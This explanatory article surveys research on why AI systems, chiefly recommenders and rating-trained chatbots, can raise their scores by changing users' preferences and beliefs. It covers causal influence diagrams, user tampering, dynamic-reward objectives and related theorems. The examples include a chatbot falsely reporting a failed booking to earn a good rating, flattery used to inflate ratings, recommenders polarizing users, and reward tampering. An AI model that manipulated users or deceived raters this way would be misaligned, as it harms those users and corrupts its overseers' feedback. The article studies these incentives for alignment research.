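# How AI systems can meet human-defined goals by changing people's preferences and judgments

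## Goals that depend on people, and three questions about influence

Many AI systems have goals that depend on how people react to them. A recommender system, the software that picks the next video, post or product a user sees, usually scores its choices by whether the user clicks, watches or buys. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Measuring success by these reactions spares designers from having to define a good video or a good answer. But it also means that a system can score well either by serving people better or by changing them so that they react more favourably to whatever it does. Researchers have worried about the second possibility since at least 2017, first for social media feeds and later for AI systems in general.

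*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) opens with a system scored on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The system can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. For news, Krueger and colleagues regard changing users as a form of cheating, which is possible because the designers specified the goal but not the means. The incentive is slightly different for a recommender that earns one point per click. A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but earns it no points, so it gains from users whose tastes are easy to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons why some tastes are easier to satisfy than others: more content exists for them, and a strong liking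 for one kind of content can produce more engagement than a neutral attitude.

### Policy, reward and horizon

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. A recommender's policy uses a history of clicks to choose the next item to show. The reward is the number that training tries to increase. Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a system tries actions, collects rewards and shifts its policy towards the actions that earned rewards, even if those rewards came several steps later. The horizon is the number of later steps that count. Designers often set it through a discount factor, which *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes as the balance between immediate and future rewards. A system with a discount factor of zero is myopic, meaning that only the present step counts.

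An invented example shows how the best policy can depend on the horizon even when the reward is always a click. Suppose a user clicks on 30 per cent of the cooking videos shown and 20 per cent of the political ones, and each political video raises the click rate for political videos by one percentage point until it reaches 60 per cent. A myopic policy shows only cooking and collects 30 clicks in 100 steps. A policy that shows only politics falls behind at first, catches up after 21 steps, and has about 52 clicks by step 100. The best policy therefore leaves the user's taste alone if the horizon is shorter than 21 steps, but produces a preference shift, a change in what the person wants or values, if the horizon is longer.

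The same split has a formal version in the study of performative prediction, meaning prediction that affects the thing it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, write θ for a model that a firm might deploy, φ for the one now in use, and D(θ) for the data that people generate once θ is running. Risk is the average error, so lower is better:

$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\big]$$

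The first term on the right is the new model's error on people as they behave today, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The bracket is the change in that error when people respond to the new model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term "steering" for pushing the bracket below zero. A firm that minimizes the whole sum can, in the words of *Performative Power* (2022), "steer the population towards more predictable behavior". The equation holds by arithmetic alone, so it doesn't establish how large the bracket is on any real platform.

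### Why the lever holds

People often discuss badly chosen objectives under the name Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once somebody uses it for control. *New paper* (2018), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a simple example. Someone who wants to be taller notices that height correlates with basketball skill, and starts practising basketball. Practice doesn't make them taller, because skill doesn't cause height. They would have avoided this mistake if they had understood cause and effect better.

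With users, a better grasp of cause and effect has the opposite result. The user's taste causes the click, so a policy can change the number of clicks by changing the taste, and a more accurate causal model lets it do so more reliably. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe a category that covers such cases, causal Goodhart, in which the optimizer's own intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. They note that this can happen even when the optimizer has no uncertainty and understands the causal connections correctly. In one variant, the optimizer acts on something that lies between the goal and the measure, roughly as a viewer lies between a good video and a click. In another, it sets the measure directly, like a teacher who changes the test scores.

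In these cases, the designer's assumption that clicks indicate good service fails while the system's score keeps rising. A preference shift is unusual even among these cases, because the clicks can still accurately reflect what the viewer likes. A viewer who has come to love political videos clicks on them because they love them. Anyone who objects has to do so on behalf of the viewer's earlier taste, or object to how the new taste came about.

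How likely is a capable system to contain a good model of the people it deals with? Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that a system able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its surroundings must have learned an approximate causal model of them. Their theorems cover only decisions that do not themselves influence the environment, which rules out the very recommender at issue. A second theorem comes closer. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can reach many different goals, each made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best possible agent. The agent's policy then fixes an estimate of every transition probability P in its environment, with an error no greater than

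$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If a transition happens half the time and the failure rate is 10 per cent, this ceiling drops from about 0.25 with ten sub-goals to about 0.075 with a hundred. For myopic agents, by contrast, they proved that a policy can be optimal for immediate outcomes and contain no information about transitions. If a user is part of the environment, the transitions include how that user changes after each action.

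The theorem is poor evidence about today's recommenders, though. Its proof assumes that the agent fully observes its environment, but people's tastes can't be observed directly. It concerns agents with many goals, while a click-maximizer has one. It also shows only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it. Still, the theorem gives reason to doubt that very capable long-horizon systems will lack a model of how people change.

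### Four things a system can change

The most familiar target is what a person likes. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues define a preference broadly in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking. They stress that people act on their preferences and also develop new ones from what they do. For example, someone who hears one genre of music every evening because it plays next may come to like it within a month.

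Changing a person's beliefs is different from changing their preferences. Krueger and colleagues point to research on the illusory truth effect, in which exposure to a fake news story made people rate it as more accurate. Such a reader may well click on more stories of the same kind without any change in what they value. Some opinions, such as those about abortion, usually mix beliefs and preferences, and Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. The difference matters in a study of real people because a correction might fix a false belief but would not change a taste.

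A system can also aim directly at a good rating. A chatbot that reports a flight as booked when the booking failed may get five stars from a user who hasn't yet discovered the error. Getting good ratings by manipulating or deceiving the rater, instead of doing the task well, is called feedback gaming. This example also depends on a false belief, but the belief is about the system's own work and only has to last until the user submits the rating.

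Finally, the makeup of an audience can change without any individual's views changing. Krueger and colleagues describe a media outlet whose inflammatory stories appeal to readers with extreme views and alienate moderates. The moderates leave, the remaining readers click more, and the recommender's figures improve although it has persuaded nobody. Krueger and colleagues coined the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change that a learning system causes in its own inputs. The term covers changes in who is in the audience as well as changes in individuals, so measuring the shift alone does not show which has happened.

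### Russell's argument about click-through

The argument reached a wide public through *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell wrote that social media algorithms typically aim to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item shown. He argued that the way to do this is to change users' preferences until they become more predictable, rather than simply to show them what they like, because it is easier to supply predictable users with items they will click on. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The algorithm therefore learns to modify its environment, which here is the user's mind, and Russell listed a resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

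Others had made the main argument earlier. In *Unknowable Manipulators*, Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017) treated the social media feed as a reinforcement learning problem and argued that it could learn to manipulate users with technology that already existed. They compared it to a bar owner who hands out free, heavily salted snacks to sell more drinks. In their online example, a feed that earns money from energy-drink advertisements learns that sales go up when it shows tired students content that keeps them awake.

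Russell's version combines a point about objectives with a claim about what had already happened. The point about objectives is sound wherever the horizon is long enough, as the cooking and politics numbers illustrate. The historical claim also requires that recommenders had long horizons, and Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that recommender policies had traditionally been myopic, with long-term optimization a growing trend. It further requires that the gain from changing people was large enough for training to detect amid the noise of ordinary clicking. The same observations could also be explained by extreme political content simply getting more clicks on the day. If the political videos in the earlier example started with a click rate of 35 per cent instead of 20, the myopic policy would show them from the first step, and the user would still end up clicking on 60 per cent of them.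 Telling the explanations apart would require knowing whether training would have produced the same policy if the videos had left their viewers unchanged.

Russell was later more careful about the evidence in an interview for a World Economic Forum podcast. He said that the platforms do not share the relevant data, that analyses of the available data are suggestive but "not conclusive", and that the claim about what the algorithms have learned rests on mathematical models. He also expected the problem to grow as AI becomes more capable: "the better the AI, the worse the outcome". A written statement by Russell on a US Senate website omits the caveats about the evidence and lists the gradual modification of people's preferences among the risks of existing systems.

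The argument now extends beyond recommenders. Russell himself proposed that AI should aim to realize human preferences, and Franklin and colleagues replied that any such attempt is futile unless it acknowledges that AI can change those preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) traces the idea from work on recommenders in 2022, through a general treatment for reinforcement learning in 2024, to Kanwal and Tran's 2026 proposal to treat alignment itself as regulating how AI influences the development of human preferences.

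### Three questions

Claims like Russell's contain three questions, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

Does the system change people? Preferences also change without it, so an answer requires a baseline of how a person's preferences would have developed without the system. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) assumes that interaction shapes preferences and measures the shift as a distance from the preferences that would have developed under a reference policy. It argues that the right reference depends on culture and on a person's stage of development. Experiments that randomly assign people to different systems can estimate such differences directly.

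One question is whether the objective rewards changing people's preferences or judgments. The answer depends on the reward, the time horizon and how people respond, and researchers can in principle find it before training a system. An objective contains an influence incentive when every optimal policy changes the person from how they would be if left alone. Researchers make this definition exact with causal diagrams.

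Did the trained system learn to seek the change? Krueger and colleagues distinguish three cases. An incentive is "present" if the behaviour would raise performance. It is "revealed" to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. It is "pursued" if the learner actually does so. A present incentive can stay hidden from a myopic algorithm because its training doesn't include the later payoff. A learner may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it had too little data, because another incentive was stronger, or by chance. A system that shows no sign of seeking influence may therefore not yet have had enough training to learn to seek it.

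A traffic forecast shows that the three questions can have different answers. In an example from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a service predicts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to that route, and traffic there increases. The service has changed what people believe and do. If it is rewarded for accuracy, this change lowers its reward, because the drivers have made the forecast wrong. If it instead earns a fee for every car that passes a row of shops on that road, the same change raises its reward. Even then, a program that computes its forecasts from road sensors by a fixed formula, and never adjusts to the fees, has not learned to send anyone past the shops.

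## Causal diagrams of when a system gains by changing its user

Researchers can often work out whether an objective rewards changing people before anyone trains a system on it. They usually use a causal influence diagram, which shows which variables affect which and marks the system's choice and its reward. Analysts had long used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) used them to predict how a system trained on a given objective would behave.

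### Nodes, arrows and incentives

A square decision node stands for what the system chooses, such as which posts to show. A diamond-shaped utility node stands for what training tries to increase, such as clicks. Round chance nodes, which Everitt and colleagues call structure nodes, stand for everything else, including the user's opinions. An arrow into a decision node means that the system has the variable's value when it chooses. Any other arrow means that one variable directly affects another. Arrows can't form a loop, so an opinion that changes over time needs a separate node for each moment.

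In the recommender example from *Agent Incentives*, the system uses a model of the user's original opinions to choose a series of posts. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the posts and the influenced opinions together determine the clicks. A system could get more clicks if it could set the user's original opinions. It chooses the posts too late to do that, but it can affect the later opinions. Everitt and colleagues say a system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when influencing that variable is both useful to the system and possible for it. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the utility.

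The path is necessary but not sufficient. Without it, no set of numbers could produce the incentive. With it, some numbers would and others wouldn't. The full definition compares two expected utilities. Write D for the decision, U for the utility, X for the variable in question and pa for the information the system has. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy,

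$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid \text{pa}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{pa}]$$

The right side is the utility the system expects from its best choice. The left side is the utility it expects from the same choice when X takes the value it would have had under some other choice d.

Suppose a series of political posts makes a user keen on politics, while a series of cooking posts leaves them indifferent to it. The user clicks on 60 per cent of the political posts if they become keen, but would click on 20 per cent if they stayed indifferent. They click on 30 per cent of the cooking posts. The political series is the best choice, so the right side is 60 per cent. The left side combines political posts with the opinions the user would have had after the cooking posts, which gives 20 per cent. Because the two sides differ, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

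Now suppose that indifferent users also click on 60 per cent of the political posts. The best policy still shows politics and the user still becomes keen, but the click rate is now 60 per cent with or without that change, so the instrumental control incentive is gone and the change is a side effect. There is still an influence incentive in the broader sense, because every best policy changes the user. A system can also have an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions when its best policy leaves them as they were. A recommender has one, for example, if it avoids an offensive post because the post would put the user off clicking.

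Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a direction. They say a system has an instrumental goal to push a variable a certain way if it can do so and the push would raise its expected reward. The diagram alone can show only whether the system is able to push the variable that way. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the causal structure in advance and can't compare the strength of different incentives. A designer couldn't, for example, use it to find out whether a recommender would gain more from changing users' tastes or from finding better cooking videos.

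### Adding the user's hidden opinions

Kasirzadeh and Evans base their diagram of media recommendation on the way engineers usually set up the problem for reinforcement learning. The state, S, is a record of the user's recent behaviour, such as clicks in each of several categories over the last hour, six hours and day. The system observes the state and makes a recommendation, which is its action, A. The state and action together determine the next state. The reward, R, comes from comparing the two states to see whether the recommendation succeeded. In this first version, every path from a recommendation to a reward runs only through click records. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider these paths safe because designers want the system to bring about records full of clicks.

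They then show with a thought experiment that the diagram leaves something out. Alice and Bob are students who have just joined a platform. The platform has shown them the same three articles about student politics, and both clicked on all three. Alice is interested in politics, whereas Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, so the diagram predicts the same response from both to an article on federal politics. But Alice is more likely to click on it, so something outside the record must affect whether a user clicks.

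Kasirzadeh and Evans represent this missing factor with a chance node, θᵀ, for the interests and opinions that the record does not capture. The node adds two arrows at each step. The first runs from the user's current interests to the next click record, and the Alice and Bob thought experiment shows why it is needed. The second runs from a recommendation to the user's interests one step later. The thought experiment doesn't support this arrow, because nothing in it changes what Alice or Bob cares about. Kasirzadeh and Evans include it because, intuitively, what people read may alter their interests, but they don't specify how. Experiments would be needed to measure how strong this effect is on a real platform.

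With both arrows in place, a new kind of path appears:

$$A_x \rightarrow \theta^T_{x+1} \rightarrow S_{x+2} \rightarrow R_{x+1}$$

A recommendation at step x changes the user's interests. The changed interests affect the user's response to the next recommendation, which determines the next reward, but they don't affect the reward for step x. A myopic system therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the user's interests in this diagram, even if its recommendations change them greatly. The diagram in *Agent Incentives* has no such delay because a single decision there covers a whole series of posts.

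### Learnable and exploited tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans give two definitions of user tampering. Tampering is learnable for a recommender if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden interests at one or more time steps. Learnability is a property of the system's situation. Tampering can't occur without it, but a system in that situation may never learn to tamper.

The other definition concerns the policy that training actually produced, π. Let π′ be the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on the user's later preferences. The recommender exploits tampering if π and π′ make different recommendations in at least one state. Testing Russell's historical claim about click-through requires this comparison.

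Under this definition, even offering some variety can count as exploiting tampering. Suppose people lose interest in cooking after five cooking videos in a row, and a recommender learns to change the subject after four. In a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences, it would have kept recommending cooking, so the two policies differ. Two training runs in the same world often end with slightly different policies, so a difference can also arise by chance. A fair test would have to compare many runs in each world. Researchers can do that in a simulator, where they can delete the arrow from recommendations to preferences, but a company can't delete it for its real users.

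### Why the user is not part of the reward function

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that it is a mistake to treat changing the user as a way of tampering with the reward, even though the user's response decides whether a recommendation earns a reward. In reward-function tampering, the system's rewards depend on its estimate of what its designers want, and its actions can alter that estimate. The system gains by making the same outcomes count for more. For example, a cleaning robot might edit its own instructions so that a dirty floor scores full marks.

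When a click recommender changes a user, it changes the probability that the user will click on a recommendation. That probability is part of the transition function, the rule for how the environment moves from one state to the next. The reward function stays fixed, because a click is worth one point both before and after the user changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore treat user tampering as a form of transition tampering.

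The classification matters because earlier researchers had designed remedies for reward-function tampering. In one, the system treats feedback as evidence about a fixed intended goal. In another, it uses the reward function it would have learned if it had followed some safe policy. In a third, it takes into account that its reward function may change later. According to Kasirzadeh and Evans, all three rely on an assumption called "uninformativity", which rules out any arrow from the true hidden parameters to the next state. In media recommendation, that would mean the user's interests had no effect on the click record, so the recommender could not learn from it what users like.

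A fourth remedy, which does not need the assumption, is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts, so that changing the real user gains it nothing. Everitt and colleagues propose this in *Agent Incentives* and stress that the model must predict what the original user would have clicked on. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that if someone became interested in politics of their own accord, the outdated model would serve them poorly. But updating the model from the user's recent clicks would let the system's influence on the user affect its rewards again.

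The argument fits recommenders that score clicks by a fixed rule. It applies less clearly to a chatbot whose developers train a reward model on people's ratings. If the chatbot's answers change how raters judge, later ratings can change the reward model too, which makes the environment and the reward function harder to separate.

### When training reveals an incentive

Kasirzadeh and Evans's "learnable" tampering is close to what Krueger and colleagues call a present incentive, and their "exploited" tampering is close to a pursued incentive. Krueger and colleagues place a revealed incentive between the two, which a learner would learn to act on with enough training. Whether an incentive is revealed depends on the learning algorithm, which a causal influence diagram does not show.

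Krueger and colleagues studied this with problems so simple that any revealed incentive should show up in behaviour. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers the immediate reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages zero points per step, while one that always defects loses half a point per step. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, which means that only the immediate reward counts, so the agent should learn to defect. With an ordinary training method, it almost always defected.

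Adding population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best, changed the result. Large populations often learned to cooperate. Learners that had cooperated earlier were collecting the delayed points when the scores were compared, so the procedure copied them. Neither the reward nor the discount factor had changed. A company that trains a myopic recommender but keeps whichever version has the most active users after a month adds a similar selection step.

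Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action, sometimes failed the same test without any selection among learners. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The agent mostly repeated its previous choice, so when it cooperated it usually also received the point earned by cooperating one step earlier, and the method wrongly credited that point to the current action. Setting the discount factor to zero removes the reward for changing users from the stated objective, but these results are good reason to check what the training procedure selects for in practice.

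### Must a capable system understand its user?

Kasirzadeh and Evans expect that an advanced reinforcement learning system would probably learn to tamper with its user wherever doing so increases its reward. One argument for this is that a capable system must understand cause and effect in its surroundings, and that those surroundings include the user. The theorem by Richens and Everitt is the most direct support for the first claim.

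They consider an agent that is told how its environment has shifted and must then choose well without retraining. A shift might fix a variable at one value, change it by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, or apply several such changes at random with known probabilities. If the agent chooses optimally under every such shift, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables upstream of the utility, including those the agent never observes. If its choices are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction has errors roughly proportional to the shortfall and may miss weak causal links.

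The proof infers the probabilities implied by an agent's policy from the point at which its decision changes. Suppose a recommender must choose between a cooking article, which gets a click 30 per cent of the time, and a political one, which gets a click only if the user is interested in politics. To find out how likely that interest is, an observer tells the recommender that, with probability q, something has removed any interest the user had, and raises q until the recommender switches from politics to cooking. If an optimal recommender switches at q = 0.5, then half the original probability of interest must equal 30 per cent, so the original probability was 60 per cent.

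The theorem applies only when the best decision depends on how the environment behaves, and it does not hold in a few finely balanced environments, such as those where a variable changes the spread of outcomes but never the average. It also assumes that decisions do not influence the environment. This assumption matters most here because it excludes the arrow from recommendations to interests in Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram, and tampering depends on that arrow.

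Richens and Everitt expected that this last condition could be dropped, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a version of the theorem without it. Their result covers agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a recommender that influences its user, and they show how to apply it to sequences of decisions with incomplete information. The theorem still requires the recommender to adapt well to a wide range of shifts, including shifts in how users respond, so getting many clicks from its present users is not enough.

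A second line of theorems assumes that agents are competent at many goals, rather than that they adapt to shifts. Richens and colleagues showed that such agents contain a model of how their environment changes, but only for fully observed environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment, provided that their failure rate is below one half. The unseen part could include a user's opinions. However, the goals in the proof refer to the hidden states themselves, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. Clicks are observations, so the extended theorem does not cover an agent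 whose goals all concern clicks.

The theorems have two further gaps that matter for people in particular. Both versions assume that the environment can get from any state to any other, but a user who deletes their account may never come back, and some changes of mind may be irreversible. The theorems also guarantee little about rare events. With goals of a hundred steps and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the original error bound for a change that happens one time in a hundred is about 1.5 percentage points, so an agent could satisfy the bound while treating the change as impossible. For example, it could do so without having learned that a certain kind of video radicalizes one viewer in a hundred.

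The case of Alice and Bob has a close parallel in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* by Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026). They proved that if two hidden situations look the same but call for different actions, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must store something in memory that distinguishes them. They illustrated this with a maze in which the up and down controls were swapped in some episodes. Agents without memory reached the goal 19 per cent of the time, while agents with memory did so 75 to 88 per cent of the time. When the agents first arrived at the fork, their internal states contained no sign of which controls were in force. After the agents with memory had tried one branch and returned, a simple classifier could identify the controls from their memory with at least 97 per cent accuracy.

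For a recommender, the article on federal politics corresponds to the first branch. A good recommender must remember that Alice clicked on it and Bob didn't. It can forget anything that doesn't affect the best action, which may include why Bob clicked on the earlier articles. The hidden fact in Yamin and colleagues' proof also stays fixed throughout an episode. The theorem is therefore better evidence that capable recommenders will infer people's tastes than that they will learn how to change them.

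Even a system that would benefit from a causal model may be unable to learn one, because, as Richens and Everitt note, no agent can learn a model that its training data do not determine. For example, in a platform's logs, people who watch more political videos may later click on more of them. The videos could have changed their tastes, or the recommender could have already detected a growing interest. Random variation in what people see would help distinguish these explanations, and a recommender that experiments on its users produces some of that variation.

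A system can also learn to change people without an explicit model of them. Kasirzadeh and Evans used Q-learning to train a recommender that learned to polarize simulated users. Q-learning only needs to estimate which recommendations lead to more reward in the long run. For a recommender with a single goal, trial and error over a long enough horizon is a more direct route to tampering than any these theorems describe.

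## Which self the system serves when preferences change

A company could reward its system for satisfying users instead of for getting clicks. But if the system can change what satisfies a user, the company still has to decide which of the user's preferences count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Whether the assistant orders the food or refuses, it goes against something she asked for.

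The assistant may also have caused the change. If its developers trained it to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, it could have learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up truly satisfied, but in a way that might have horrified her before the change.

### A reward function for each state of mind

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and one reward function R that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them and call the result a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP:

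$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle, \qquad T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Here θ is the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could reach under some policy. The transition function covers the person as well as their surroundings, so an action can change θ.

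Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, which scores every possible step, even those taken while the person is in another state. A sober person, for example, can have firm views about how a bartender should treat them when they are drunk. This is the main difference from the causal diagrams of click recommenders, where a click was worth one point however much the user had changed.

Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from that person's evaluations at that moment. Someone who drops a false belief, or who is just tired, may therefore count as having a new reward function. Carroll and colleagues would rather separate such changes from changes in preference, but they doubt that current methods can. So a system that influences someone's reward function in a DR-MDP does not necessarily change their preferences.

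### Bob and the conspiracy content

In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. His two reward functions score the actions as follows:

| Who is judging | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
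| Converted Bob | −100 | +100 |

Original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy content, even if he somehow became a conspiracy theorist. Converted Bob wants it always to do so, even if he later stopped being one. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal by every reachable reward function. With H for the horizon and R_θ(t) for the score that cognitive state θ gives to step t, that means

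$$\nexists\, \pi \ \text{ such that } \ \forall \theta \in \Theta: \ \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} \ \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(t)\Big]$$

Bob's case meets the definition. Over ten steps, original Bob's reward function gives 100 points to doing nothing and −1,000 to constant conspiracy content. Converted Bob's reward function gives −1,000 to doing nothing and +1,000 to constant conspiracy content.

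Most people would probably side with original Bob. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues use the same four payoffs in a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but once energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Siding with the later self may seem more appealing in this case, although nudging Diana against her wishes could also be paternalistic.

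Because the two cases are mathematically identical, no formula that uses only the payoffs and transitions can favour original Bob in one and energized Diana in the other. Getting both answers requires more information, perhaps about how each change happened. Carroll and colleagues accept that a richer description of the person might include this information, but they doubt that designers could collect everything relevant.

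Data from real people can be just as hard to interpret. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes two groups of participants whose moral decisions depended on fewer features of the scenarios in later sessions. An AI should arguably follow their earlier decisions if they had stopped considering all the information, but their later ones if they had worked out what mattered to them.

### Three objectives

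An objective for a DR-MDP has to specify which cognitive state scores each step. It can use the person's state at that step, θ_t, their state at the end, θ_H, or their state at the start, θ_0. The choice greatly changes the totals for Bob over ten steps:

| Objective | Sum to maximize | Always do nothing | Always show the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | 100 | 800 |
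| Final reward | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(t)$ | 100 | 1,000 |
| Initial reward | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | 100 | −1,000 |

Real-time reward resembles how recommenders are trained with reinforcement learning, because each click reflects what the user likes at the time. Under this objective, Bob's first exposure to the content subtracts 100 points and each later one adds 100. Showing the content at every step therefore totals 100(H − 2) points over H steps, compared with 10H for doing nothing. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps (20 points to 0), but showing the content scores higher over three (100 to 30), and its lead grows by 90 points with each further step.

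Final reward resembles training on retrospective ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, raters compare finished answers and the chatbot learns to produce the kind they choose. Final reward is appealing because people often judge better in hindsight, but the system's actions also affect the preferences they judge with. Even with a horizon of one step, the system earns 100 points for converting Bob and 10 for doing nothing, because Bob uses his new preferences to score the exposure that converted him.

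Initial reward resembles a two-stage method in which developers learn a model of what someone wants and then train a system to maximize that model's scores. It fully protects Bob's original preferences. Carroll and colleagues show its drawback with Charlie, who endorses unhealthy thought patterns at the time a therapy chatbot's developers learn his preferences. After long-horizon training on that fixed model, the chatbot may encourage those patterns even if Charlie would later have come to question them.

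### Why a long horizon favours influence

Bob's payoffs are invented, but real-time reward doesn't favour influence only because of those numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result, Theorem 1, for a class of cases with two cognitive states, θ_N and θ_I. The person starts in θ_N and can move to θ_I only if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach, after which they can never return. The sets of states and actions are finite, and nothing happens by chance.

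Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the long-run average real-time reward per step when the system follows policy π from state s and the person starts in θ. Let s′ be the state just after the influence action, and let Π_N be the policies that never influence the person. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

$$\bar{r}(\pi, s', \theta_I) - \max_{\pi_N \in \Pi_N} \bar{r}(\pi_N, s_0, \theta_N) > \epsilon$$

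If a person can yield a higher average reward when influenced than they ever could uninfluenced, then over a long enough horizon, every policy that is optimal by real-time reward influences the person. The real-time reward objective therefore creates an incentive to influence people. Influence here means a change from how the person's cognitive states would develop if the system did nothing.

The proof constructs a policy that takes the shortest route to the influence action and then follows π. Getting there may lose reward, but it takes a fixed number of steps. In a finite world without chance, any very long sequence of events consists mostly of repeated loops, so a policy that leaves the person alone can beat the best long-run average for such policies by only a bounded total amount. The influencing policy's long-run average is higher by more than ε per step, so its lead over h steps is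 at least εh − C for some constant C. Once h exceeds C/ε, no policy that leaves the person alone can be optimal.

For Bob, the lead is 90H − 200, which becomes positive at the third step. The theorem doesn't strictly cover him, because doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. If his conversion were permanent, the theorem would apply, and neither policy's total would change.

The theorem puts no limit on how long the horizon must be, and it doesn't show that training would find the influencing policy. A platform would also have to check empirically whether it meets the theorem's condition that changed users are more rewarding on average. A designer might shorten the horizon, but some kinds of influence, such as clickbait, increase reward immediately.

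### Serving what people want now

Real-time reward is one way to formalize the idea that a system should serve what people want now. The person living through each moment scores it, so a system that plans ahead also counts the wants it will create. Converting Bob is optimal because his future self will want what the system then provides.

A defender of real-time reward might accept this result because, if the payoffs are right, Bob's later enjoyment outweighs his earlier objection. Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument assumes one can add up a person's welfare over time and compare the scores of their different selves. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. A click recommender makes the comparison without justification, because it counts a click from the earlier or the later Bob as one point.

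Letting original Bob object more strongly would not help either. To prevent his conversion over ten steps, he would have to score the first exposure below −800. Converted Bob could then raise his own scores until conversion again gave the higher total, original Bob could lower his further, and this could continue indefinitely.

In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, maximising real-time reward leads a system to take an action that the person never wants. One can read the example's numbers as a story about flattery. A user gives a plain answer 5 points and a flattering one 0. After flattery, the user is in a generous mood and gives a plain answer 25 points and a flattering one 20. The user prefers plain answers by 5 points in both moods, so there is no ambiguity about which the system should give. Yet ten plain answers earn 50 points, while nine flattering answers followed by a plain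 one earn 185, because flattery keeps the user generous.

A more careful version of the reply has the system make a new plan at every step. At time t, it chooses the action that begins the best plan for the next H steps, as judged throughout by the person's present reward function:

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+H-1} R_{\theta_t}(\tau)\Big]$$

This protects original Bob, because his converted self's approval no longer counts in favour of converting him. But if something else turns him into a conspiracy theorist, the system will show him conspiracy content from then on. It will also order Alice's fast food despite her earlier instruction, even if she gave that instruction because she expected her resolve to weaken. Personalized assistants come close to this version when they target the preferences they currently infer for a user, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social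 Norms* describes.

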